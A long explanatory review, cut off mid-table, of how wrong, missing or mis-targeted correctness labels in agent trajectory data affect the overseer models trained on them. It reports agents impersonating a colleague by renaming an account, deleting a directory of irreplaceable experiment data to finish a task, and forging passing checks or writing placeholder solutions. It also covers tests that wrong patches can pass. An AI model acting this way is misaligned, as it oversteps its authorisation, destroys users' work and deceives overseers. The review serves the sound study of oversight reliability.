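# Noisy and partial correctness labels in agent trajectory data used to train overseers

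## Agent runs, overseers and the labels they learn from

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or operate a website. It works through a task in many small steps. Agents complete far more runs than people can read, so developers train other models to judge the runs. Researchers call these models reward models, critics or verifiers; here, *overseer* covers all of them. An overseer learns from recorded runs with labels that mark a run as a success or failure, or a single step as good or bad. Many of these labels are wrong, and many runs have none. Other labels come from a rule that marks every step according to the run's final result. How far an overseer can be trusted depends on which of these faults are in its training data and which of them it learns.

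### The agent loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. A program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model returns a final message. That message ends the run, but it isn't evidence that the work is correct. The agent's main product is usually the changed code, which somebody has to check separately.

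A *trajectory*, or *episode*, is the full record of one run on one task. It consists of the request, the agent's thoughts and actions, and whatever the environment returned. In a short run, the program only adds to the prompt, so the last prompt contains nearly the whole trajectory. Past a certain length, however, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute, and part of the model's reasoning is encrypted. A developer who saves only the final prompt may therefore have an incomplete record of what the agent did.

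Real users also come back with corrections, so Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, split each conversation into segments. Each segment runs from a user message to the point where the agent signals that it has finished. A benchmark task normally has one segment, but a conversation with a real user has several, and later segments may overwrite code written in earlier ones.

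### Kinds of overseer

An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a whole run. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built one for coding agents, called SWE-RM. It takes in the complete trajectory and outputs a single word, YES if the task was solved or NO if it was not. Its score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The training labels come from running tests on the code that each agent produced. Much of the overseer's appeal is that it needs no tests once trained. Good tests are scarce, and a pass/fail result cannot rank two runs that both pass.

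A *process reward model* scores individual steps. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), researchers first developed such models extensively for mathematical reasoning and later extended them to agents. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, points out that a step in a written proof has a known effect, whereas an environment may respond unpredictably to an agent's action. His model estimates how well the agent will do if it takes a given action after a given history and then carries on as usual. To get training targets, he runs the agent many times on the same tasks, finds all the runs that passed through the same history and action, and averages the rewards that followed. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, and later rewards count in full, that average is the share of those runs that succeeded.

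A model called a *critic* or a *verifier* can be of either design. Wang and colleagues' critic predicts a segment's success together with 24 features of what happened in it, such as insufficient testing or a misunderstood request. Training can also blur the line between the two designs. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes out its reasoning, then a label for each step, then a verdict on the outcome. Only the verdict earns reward, but the step judgments can still improve. A bad outcome label can therefore affect the step judgments of a model that never trained on step labels.

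The labels come from three main sources. A *checker* is a program that decides whether a run passes or fails, such as a test suite. A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade the run, and an *annotator* is a person who grades it. Many papers use "verifier" for both the checker that makes the labels and the model that learns from them.

### What developers use overseers for

Overseers are most often used to choose among several attempts. Shum and colleagues had a coding model attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, 32 times, and submitted the attempt that SWE-RM scored highest. This raised the share of tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0%. Choudhury used scores to choose actions within a run, in a text game about household chores. At every turn, the agent proposed 16 actions and took the one with the highest score, which raised the success rate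 from 73.9% to 84.3% for one of his agents.

An overseer can also save computation by stopping early. In principle, it could use step scores to end a hopeless run halfway. Wang and colleagues tested a coarser method, generating attempts one after another and stopping at the first that scored above 0.5, with a limit of eight. On tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, this beat a random choice by 17.7 percentage points and needed 1.35 attempts on average.

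They also used the critic to filter training data, but the evidence that this helped is weaker. After training on the segments the critic ranked highest, a coding model solved 239 of 500 tasks, up from 233, a difference that could easily be chance. Selecting segments by what actually happened to the code afterwards gave 252, so the critic achieved only part of the gain that came from using real outcomes.

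Supplying reward for reinforcement learning is more demanding than picking the best attempt. The agent's runs are each scored, and it shifts towards whatever scored well, so the scores have to be sensible for mediocre runs as well as for the best one. Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score to the test result and reached 54.8% on the benchmark, against 51.8% with tests alone. They also compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, and found that training was steady with one but collapsed with the other.

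Finally, an overseer can flag runs for people to review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran a monitoring system over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months. People could not have read that many, but specialist teams reviewed the about 1,000 conversations that set off moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from staff who were testing the system on purpose.

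### One coding episode, from request to label

Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, includes a component that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers fixed this, and the builders of SWE-bench turned the complaint and the fix into a task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what happened to agents that attempted it.

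The agent receives the complaint and the code from before the fix. Suppose it finds where the component collects type information, adds a function that reads the hints, tries the user's example and sees the type appear in the diagram. It reports success and the run ends. The checker then runs two sets of tests that the agent never saw: tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and tests that check that nothing else broke. It labels the run a success only if every test passes.

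The maintainers' fix introduced a function named `get_annotation`, which a test file imports by name. The complaint never mentions this function. If an agent solves the problem with a function of another name, the test fails with an import error and the run is labeled "failure". An outcome reward model like SWE-RM, if trained on this run, is trained to answer NO for work that is sound from beginning to end.

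The first way a label can fail is by being wrong, though that depends on what "correct" means. Tests can accept incorrect code as well as reject correct code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and found a change to the data library pandas that passed every original test while ignoring one of the options a caller can set. The way SWE-Gym was built doesn't guard against either error. Its builders confirmed that the reference fix passes the tests and that the old code fails them, but not how the tests treat other code. In a task from the library moto, the tests enforced a requirement that the request didn't state. After the auditors added one sentence stating it, a small model solved the task in seven of eight attempts, up from none.

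Labels can also be missing. If the pylint agent had been working for a real user, there would have been no hidden tests. In Wang and colleagues' data from real use, only 4% of segments have a label based on how much of the agent's code survived. Other segments get a label only through a rule. When a project's maintainers accept a proposed change, every segment that contributed to it is labeled "merged", whatever that segment did. Similarly, a rule that copied the pylint failure onto every step would label the step where the agent correctly found the fault as bad.

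### Two error rates, and what accuracy hides

For an outcome label, a *false positive* is a failed episode labelled as a success and a *false negative* is a successful episode labelled as a failure. (In work on alarms the positive case is often the bad one, which reverses the terms.) The *false-positive rate* is the share of truly failed episodes that get a success label. The *false-negative rate* is the share of truly successful episodes that get a failure label. *Youden's index*, J, combines them:

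J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

W. J. Youden proposed the index J in 1950 for medical tests. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the checkers that supply reward to language models. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that passes runs at random has J = 0. A checker with a negative J passes failed runs at a higher rate than successful ones.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 episodes, 400 truly succeed. The checker wrongly passes 15% of the 600 failures (90 episodes) and wrongly rejects 10% of the 400 successes (40 episodes).

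| | Labelled success | Labelled failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Truly failed | 90 | 510 | 600 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

J is 1 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.75. This equals the difference between the share of real successes labelled as successes (90%) and the share of real failures labelled as successes (15%). In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) express the same relation through the average label, which is 0.15 for runs that really failed and 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90 for runs that really succeeded.

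The checker is right 870 times out of 1,000, so its "label accuracy" is 87%. That figure fits neither kind of label. Of the 450 success labels, 20% are wrong; of the 550 failure labels, about 7% are. Other checkers with exactly 130 errors would also score 87%:

| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Wrong among success labels | Wrong among failure labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
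| The example | 15% | 10% | 0.75 | 90 of 450 | 40 of 550 |
| All errors are false positives | 21.7% | 0% | 0.78 | 130 of 530 | 0 of 470 |
| All errors are false negatives | 0% | 32.5% | 0.68 | 0 of 270 | 130 of 730 |

The last checker is the best choice for clean examples of good work to train an agent on, even though it has the lowest J. It yields only 270 runs, but all of them are sound. The second is better for reliable examples of failure.

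The difference grows when the tasks get harder. If the checker's two error rates stay the same but only 100 of the 1,000 episodes succeed, it passes 90 real successes and 135 failures, so 60% of its success labels are wrong. Its accuracy falls only from 87% to 85.5%. A useless checker that marked every run as a failure would be 90% accurate on these episodes, with a J of 0.

This also explains why false positives tend to do more harm when an agent can try again. Suppose a developer reruns the agent until the checker passes an attempt. A false negative leads to an extra attempt, but a false positive ends the search with bad work. On the harder tasks, the search ends with bad work 60% of the time, however many attempts are allowed (assuming that errors on separate attempts are independent). *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) notes the same asymmetry. It reports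 28 defects in its own checking code, all but one of which were first blamed on the model. Of the 28, 24 were false negatives and 2 were false positives. This imbalance may partly reflect where people look, since they are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass.

Published error figures also need care because their denominators differ. Zhang and colleagues report that 26.1% of the distinct passing patches they examined were wrong. This is comparable to the 20% of success labels that are wrong in the example, and is not a false-positive rate. They also found that 55% of audited tasks have a test that rejects some correct fix, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, is broken. Both of these figures are shares of tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* relays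 an audit by Datacurve in which SWE-Bench Pro's checkers accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. The wording could mean the two error rates defined above, which would make J about 0.68, or shares of all runs, which would make both error rates higher and J lower.

The two rates and the share of true successes are enough to rebuild the whole table, but they are only averages. The 40 wrongly rejected runs might be scattered at random, or they might all come from a few tasks like the pylint one, where the checker rejects any fix that lacks a particular function name. Gupta and Joshi call the first kind of error random and the second systematic. The table is the same in both cases, but only the systematic errors contain a pattern that an overseer could learn.

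## What a correctness label claims

The pylint run got a failure label for code that was sound. As a record of what the test suite returned, though, that label is accurate. It is a false negative only for a developer who reads it as a verdict on the agent's work. An error rate therefore presupposes a *target*, the fact that the label should report. Datasets of agent runs use at least five:

1. *Checker result*: the program that inspected the final state returned "pass".
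2. *User served*: the run achieved what the user asked for, used only actions the user had authorised, and left intact whatever had to stay intact.
3. *Sound step*: the agent's thought and action were right given the request and everything the agent had seen before the step.
4. *Value drop*: the step lowered the probability that this agent would go on to succeed.
5. *First mistake*: the step is the earliest incorrect one in the run.

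The checker result is the easiest to record correctly, since anyone can rerun the checker. Judging whether the run served the user takes more knowledge. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish completing a task from completing it within the rules, and add that stopping safely can be the right result if the task allows it. They describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The run failed, but even if the server had been running at the end, renaming the account would have been an unauthorised change that a test of the server would not have detected.

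Soundness must be judged without hindsight, using only the evidence the agent had at the time. This is difficult because an agent may form a false belief when it had no way to know better, then keep it after contrary evidence appears. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) therefore separates the step where an error originates from the first step where the agent commits to it despite having seen contrary evidence. Only the later commitment is unsound in the sense used here.

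Which step is the "first mistake" depends on what counts as incorrect, and some datasets use a causal test instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as one whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and takes the earliest if there are several. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model mark the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, and in 37 of 88 runs it chose a step before the human-labelled decisive one.

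The causal test is also loose, because Zhang, Yin and colleagues allow the actions after the corrected step to change so that they are correct too. Fixing almost any early step would then make the run succeed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead has the same agents replay the rest of the run, and defines a decisive step only if some single correction makes the run succeed. But agents behave partly at random, so a replay may succeed without any correction, and a meaningful test has to compare the probability of success with and without the correction.

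### Prefix value and the drop at a step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, supply the definitions. Let h_t be the history after t steps: the request, the agent's actions and what the environment returned. The agent may take at most B steps, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The *prefix value* is

V(h_t) = Pr(Y = 1, if the agent continues from h_t with B − t steps left)

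Before the first step, this is the agent's pass rate on the task, p. After the last step, T, it equals Y. The *value drop* at step t is

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

In the sum over a whole run, every value between the first and the last cancels:

Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T = p − Y

The drops in an agent's chance of success over a failed run add up to its initial pass rate. Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time, and in one failed run its chance of success goes from 0.60 to 0.65, 0.25, 0.30, 0.05 and finally 0. The drops are −0.05, 0.40, −0.05, 0.25 and 0.05, which sum to 0.60. Dividing each drop by 0.60 gives that step's share of the loss. The second step's share is two thirds, and the first and third steps have negative shares because they improved the agent's chances.

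These numbers apply only to one agent with one budget. A mistake that a strong agent would repair may cause a weak one to fail. If an agent never solves the task, p is always 0, so every drop is also 0, however badly the agent works. The value of p also depends on how Y is determined. Shen and colleagues use the task's own tests, so on the pylint task p would largely be the chance of picking the right function name.

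A drop can also come from bad luck. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) splits the result of a run into the starting value, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of chance in the environment. Suppose the same agent, with a 60% chance of success, requests a file from a server that is down one time in ten. Its chance rises to 70% if it gets the file and falls to 20% if it doesn't. On average the request leaves it at 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.65, so this was a good move. If the server happens to be down, the step still shows a drop of 0.40, because the action added 0.05 and bad luck took away 0.45. The drop measures the agent's choice alone only where the environment responds predictably, and even there it compares that choice with the agent's own average behaviour.

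### Noise, wrong target and chance

People use "noise" for three problems that need different remedies. The first is *label error*, where a label is wrong about what it is meant to judge, as when an annotator doesn't notice that the agent misread a file. Better labelling fixes this, and extra labels average out the random part of the error.

A label with a *wrong target* may be perfectly accurate, but about something the overseer isn't meant to judge. Collecting more such labels only trains the overseer to judge that other thing more precisely.

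A sound run may also fail by *chance*, and its failure label is then true. Shen and colleagues ran one agent eight times on each of 150 software tasks. It passed every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. On the other 45, the same agent with the same settings sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Not all of that variation is luck in Pan and Schölkopf's sense, because the agent may have made a mistake in one attempt and avoided it in another.

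Whether a label is an error depends on its target. Suppose a developer copies a run's final failure onto a sound early step from which the agent had a 70% chance of success. The resulting 0 is wrong as a label of the step's soundness, but it is valid evidence about prefix value, since a failure is expected 30% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that the success count from several restarts is also a noisy estimate of prefix value. If the true value is 0.2, eight restarts will all fail about 17% of the time, and recording the value as zero would then be a label error.

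Results from mathematical reasoning offer some evidence that the choice of target matters. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on labels from restarts, which estimate value, with models trained on step judgments by a language model or by people, which concern correctness. One test measured how well each model located the first error in a solution, using a score out of 100 that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The model trained on restart labels scored 40.1, the one trained on a language model's labels for the same solutions scored 46.5, and the one trained on human labels scored 56.5 with less than a third as much data. The order reversed when the models picked the best of eight answers, though the gaps were small (65.9% for restart labels, 65.3% for the language model's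 labels and 64.9% for human labels). Restart labels also contain more errors, so the target can't explain all of the difference, but one would expect a reversal if the models had learned different things.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Checker result | User served | Sound step | Value drop | First mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved run that deleted the only copy of an experiment | Pass | No | Doubtful | None; value probably rose | None, if only harm to the task counts |
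| Wrong click, undone at once | Unaffected | Unaffected | Depends on what the page showed | Small, mostly regained | The click, if it was unsound |
| Sound step in a run lost earlier | Fail | No | Yes | About zero | An earlier step |
| Failure with no single decisive mistake | Fail | No | Possibly yes at every step | Many small drops | None, or an arbitrary choice |

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and released a labelled selection as a benchmark called Traverse. In one example in the paper, an agent that was building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The run counted as solved, but the directory had held weeks of computation for an experiment. Rahman and colleagues call every step locally reasonable,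 which seems too generous because the agent didn't establish what was in the directory before deleting it. The deletion helped the agent finish, so an annotator labelling progress on the task would have no reason to mark it as an error.

A language model audited all the runs for safety and flagged 65 unsafe actions, 54% of which were in steps labeled "correct". Such cases are rare. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action, depending on which model judged them. But these are among the runs a human reviewer would most want to see, and an overseer that reproduced the checker results perfectly could still miss all of them.

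A two-way choice between correct and incorrect is too coarse for the undone click. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) add a neutral label for exploration in *AgentProcessBench*. A click that tests an unfamiliar button gets 0, a click that the page had already ruled out gets −1, and going back gets +1 because it corrects an error. They also point out that many mistakes with tools, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

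Conventions differ most over how to label the steps after a mistake. Suppose an agent settles on the wrong file at step 5 and writes a careful test for it at step 20. Fan and colleagues label the test −1 because it depends on the earlier mistake, and they keep assigning −1 until the agent corrects itself or moves to an unrelated subtask. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, label the whole run up to each step, so every step after a mistake is also marked wrong. That suits a chain of mathematical deductions, but an agent can reopen the right file and recover. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses only the position of the first error, because correctness may become ambiguous afterwards. Rahman and colleagues judge each step by itself, so the test could count as correct. A developer who pooled these datasets would get contradictory labels for the same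 behaviour even if no annotator had made an error.

Some failures have no decisive mistake. Rahman and colleagues counted 588 of them, 43% of all failed runs, and interpret them as failures that build up gradually. Some might instead be sound runs that a faulty checker rejected or that had bad luck. Value drops can represent gradual failure directly, since many steps can each account for a small share of the loss. Shen and colleagues found this to be the more common pattern in the failures they measured. *DCFA* (2026) labels only the step whose correction would help most. This method always picks a step, but the label doesn't show whether that step accounted for most of the loss or a tenth of it.

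Fan and colleagues also infer from the higher proportion of incorrect steps in failed runs that failures come from accumulated mistakes. Their labelling rule weakens that inference because one early mistake followed by ten steps that depend on it would produce eleven labels of −1.

### Traverse's definition of an error

Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it meets three conditions. It must be a decision that changes the state, meaning a thought or action the agent commits to rather than a passive look at the environment. It must be wrong on the evidence available at that point. And it must be a step that "sends the task away from any path that could still solve it". They add that correctness is local, so a run can contain an error and still succeed if a later step offsets it.

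Read literally, the condition about paths rules such recoveries out. If no path to a solution remains, no later step can find one. Yet their data contain hundreds of recoveries:

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Has a first mistake | 343 | 779 |
| Has no first mistake | 808 | 588 |

The annotators must have applied a weaker rule, perhaps that a step is a mistake if it leaves the routes that lead to a solution, whether or not the agent later returns. This is the only workable reading for software, because an agent can reverse almost any edit. However, it doesn't settle how far off the route a step has to go, so it's unclear whether the undone click, which left the route for one step, counts as a mistake. Two annotators working separately agreed substantially on where the first mistake was, so they evidently shared a working rule that the written definition doesn't fully express.

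Rahman and colleagues gave the language models they tested on the benchmark a prompt that defines an error differently, as a mistake that "directly contributes to a wrong outcome" or prevents a correct solution. Under that definition, a mistake that the agent fully repaired is not an error. A judge that answered "no mistake" for one of the 343 solved runs could therefore be following its prompt while contradicting the annotators. The definition also reintroduces hindsight, since the judge has to consider how the run turned out.

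A deeper problem is that the definition combines two criteria. A step is labeled incorrect only if it is wrong on the evidence, which concerns its soundness, and leads away from a solution, which is close to a value drop. "Correct" therefore covers careless steps that didn't hurt the task, such as the deleted directory, and sensible steps that did. Separate labels for soundness and effect on the task would have distinguished these cases.

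### Scoring by promise and progress

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's decisions have no clear-cut correctness, with the undone click as its example. Instead of correctness, it scores *promise*, the probability of success after an action, and *progress*, the change in that probability from before the action. With a pass/fail reward, promise is the prefix value after the step. In a predictable environment, which the paper assumes, progress is the value drop with its sign reversed.

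Treating the label as a probability of success accounts for recovery, since the probability can fall and rise again. But an action can be wrong even if the agent easily recovers from it. An agent that wants to buy a shirt and clicks "Returns" has misread the page, whether or not it goes back.

Progress is worth measuring alongside promise because promise depends heavily on the starting point. A blunder that takes a nearly finished run from 0.95 to 0.80 still has twice the promise of a clever step that takes a struggling one from 0.10 to 0.40. Xi and colleagues give a weaker reason, that promise alone can undervalue a necessary detour, such as leaving a page to log in before posting a comment. If promise is the probability of eventual success, going to the login page already scores well, because the agent can't comment without logging in. The example does count against judging a step by how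 close to the goal the agent appears to be.

Value is the natural target for deciding which run to continue or restart, but a poor one for deciding which runs a person should review, because it reflects only the definition of success used to compute it. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check. If the checker accepts the forgery, the step that created it may show the most progress in the run, even if every probability is measured exactly.

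## Errors of automatic pass/fail checks

A checker can pass a forged result because it examines only part of the finished work, or reject good work because it tests for something the request doesn't require. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that which of these errors a checker makes depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type. Still, test suites, rules and judges tend to err in different ways.

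### Test suites

Coding benchmarks often take their tests from the change that originally fixed the problem. The maintainers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests can depend too heavily on its details and check too little else.

In February 2026, OpenAI examined this strictness in the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, like the function name in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, they checked for things that weren't in the request. For example, one request from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the original change fixed three and the tests cover all of them. Because OpenAI picked tasks that its model kept failing, 59.4% is a poor estimate for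 the whole benchmark. The reviewers found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the unreviewed tasks may include more.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports far fewer wrong rejections. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review changes written by agents. Among 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, they found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

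Both results can be right, because a larger share of a strong agent's failures comes from faulty tasks. Suppose 50 of 500 tasks have tests that reject every correct fix. An agent that correctly solves 40% of both the faulty and the sound tasks gets 320 failure labels, of which 20 (6%) are wrong. An agent that correctly solves 90% of each gets 95 failure labels, of which 45 (47%) are wrong. The false-negative rate is 10% for both agents. Failure labels therefore become less reliable as agents improve, even if the tests stay the same.

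Success labels on such tasks are also flawed, because they partly reflect whether the agent had seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the request didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. Investigating agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken, while engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken. Lax tests were a small part of the problem, affecting 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. The audit may well have missed some lax tests, because the filter relied partly on records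 of failed attempts, and a run that a lax test wrongly passes isn't recorded as a failure.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether 4,487 runs that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks were correct. For each run, a language model looked for requirements that the agent's code might violate and wrote tests for them. A new test counted against the run only if the reference fix passed it, the agent's code failed it, and a second model agreed that the request required the behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing runs were wrong. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark whose builders wrote their tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones.

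In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found much lower error rates in public training data, where developers had kept runs because they passed their tests. He ran the agents' code and the reference fix on the same inputs, and language models judged whether the differences mattered. Wrong fixes made up 60 of 873 runs (6.9%) in the data behind one open coding agent, and 5.4% and 2.3% of runs in two other training sets. On DeepSWE, he confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing runs (0.9%) as wrong.

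The gap between Yao and colleagues' 43.5% and Rajan's 0.9%, on versions of the same benchmark, seems to come mostly from the standard of proof, although the two audits covered different runs and Rajan left out tasks whose tests had already been fixed. Of Rajan's 1,344 runs, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement that the instructions state, which is close to Yao and colleagues' figure. Two models both labeled 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review of the 47 confirmed 12 and left 15 undecided. So both audits found that about two in five passing runs depart from the reference, but they used different standards for counting a departure as an error. Rajan calls his count a lower bound. Language models made the final decision in both audits, so neither figure is conclusive.

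Acceptance by maintainers is a stricter standard still. METR's maintainers reviewed 265 agent-written changes that had passed the tests and 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes. The maintainers' reasons ranged from bugs and damage to other code to poor style. If the target is working code, a success label on untidy code that works is correct, so "half" overstates how many of these labels are wrong. The agents also could not revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would.

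### Tasks that a wrong patch can pass

Rajan's main audit measures the share of tasks whose tests accept a wrong patch when someone deliberately looks for one. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests for 11 of 49 sampled tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. When a stronger model searched for such patches, the share averaged 57.8% over three attempts. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the count was between 2 and 4 of 16.

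The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave about 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified and at least 25% for R2E-Gym, and Gupta and Joshi still quote those figures. Rajan lowered the SWE-bench Verified figure after finding that only the correct fix passed in three of the 14 tasks he had flagged. Even the revised figure is on the high side, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be acceptable. The difference showed up on an input that the request describes in only 4 of the 49 tasks (8.2%). The 49 tasks also come from just two projects.

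These figures describe wrong solutions the tests would accept, not how often ordinary runs produce them. A harder search for such solutions raises the figures, but an agent trying to solve the problem usually doesn't submit one. On SWE-bench Verified, where over half the sampled tasks could be passed with a wrong solution, Yao and colleagues rejected 7.6% of ordinary passing runs. The share of vulnerable tasks matters more once training rewards an agent for passing the tests.

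Adding tests to catch wrong patches can make a check reject correct ones. Rajan had a language model write such tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected correct work. Even after those are discarded, some of the remaining tests catch nothing. In one round, a judge reported that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later procedure ran each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

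Repairing tasks by hand is slow and leaves some errors in place. The owners of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found wrong patches that passed the checks on 23 of them.

### Rules and judges on web tasks

The checker for a web task is usually a rule that compares the agent's answer, the final URL or the contents of a page with what the task's author expected. Such rules tend to err by rejecting correct results that have an unexpected form.

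In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested five web benchmarks' own rules and 12 judges against expert labels, which they treated as correct. They collected 1,302 runs by four agents on 351 tasks from the benchmarks. Six experts, all researchers who work on web agents, labelled the runs for success, unwanted side effects and repetitive loops. A second expert relabelled one agent's runs on the benchmark WebArena and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time.

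The rules' success labels were correct 83.8% of the time, but the rules identified only 55.9% of the true successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence was marked as a failure because the rule accepted only the bare name. The judges identified more of the true successes, but their success labels were less reliable. GPT-4o reading a text version of the final page had the most reliable success labels of any judge, and only 69.8% of them were correct, though it identified 83.1% of the true successes.

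These percentages mean that for every 100 runs that truly succeeded, the rules passed about 67 runs (56 successes and about 11 failures), undercounting successes by a third. The judge passed about 119 (83 successes and about 36 failures), overcounting successes by a fifth.

The errors also changed the order of the agents. These are the success rates on WebArena:

| Model behind the agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
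|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts rated GPT-4o well above Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules and the judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher. If an evaluator's two error rates were the same for every agent and J was positive, the gaps between agents would shrink but their order would stay the same, apart from chance. Chance may have played a part, because each agent had only about 78 runs and the reversals depend on two or three of them. But the rules counted 13 fewer successes than the experts did for GPT-4o and only three fewer for Qwen2.5-VL. That could happen if, for example, one agent tends to answer in full sentences and the other doesn't.

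In a later audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs labelled as failures, 93 of them from Lù and colleagues' collection and the rest from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The rule-based checks had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs on WebArena (22%), 8 of 57 on OSWorld (14%) and none of 24 on WorkArena, where they check particular fields in business records. Another seven of the 150 failures came from broken tasks, such as searches that hit a bot-blocking page.

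Dong and colleagues' 22% is a share of failure labels, while Lù and colleagues' figures imply that the rules missed 44% of true successes. For WebArena alone, Lù and colleagues' results imply that the rules missed about 46% of true successes and that these misses made up about 24% of failure labels, so the two studies agree closely on that benchmark. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit doesn't measure wrong passes.

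### Checkers that read more of the record

A rule can be very accurate if it can read exactly what the agent changed. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people graded 120 completed desktop tasks. Rules that read each application's internal state matched their grades on 113 tasks, and a judge working from the same list of requirements matched them on 95. Some failed runs look nearly right on a screen, and the judge also saw only a narrow window of the terminal, so it had to guess the rest.

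*ARE* (2025) describes a checker that combines rules with a language-model judge. ARE is a platform from Meta whose benchmark sets tasks on a simulated smartphone. For each task, annotators recorded the shortest list of state-changing actions that solves it. The checker ignores the agent's read-only actions, since there are many good ways to look something up. It first confirms that the agent used the same tools as the annotators' list, the same number of times, then pairs each listed action with one of the agent's. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly, while the language model decides whether two message texts are equivalent. The checker also tests the order of the actions and, where it matters, their timing.

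Meta tested the checker on 450 hand-labelled trajectories and compared it with a plain judge that received all the agent's actions and the same criteria in one prompt. Both used the same language model.

| | Agreement with people | Success labels that were right | True successes recognised |
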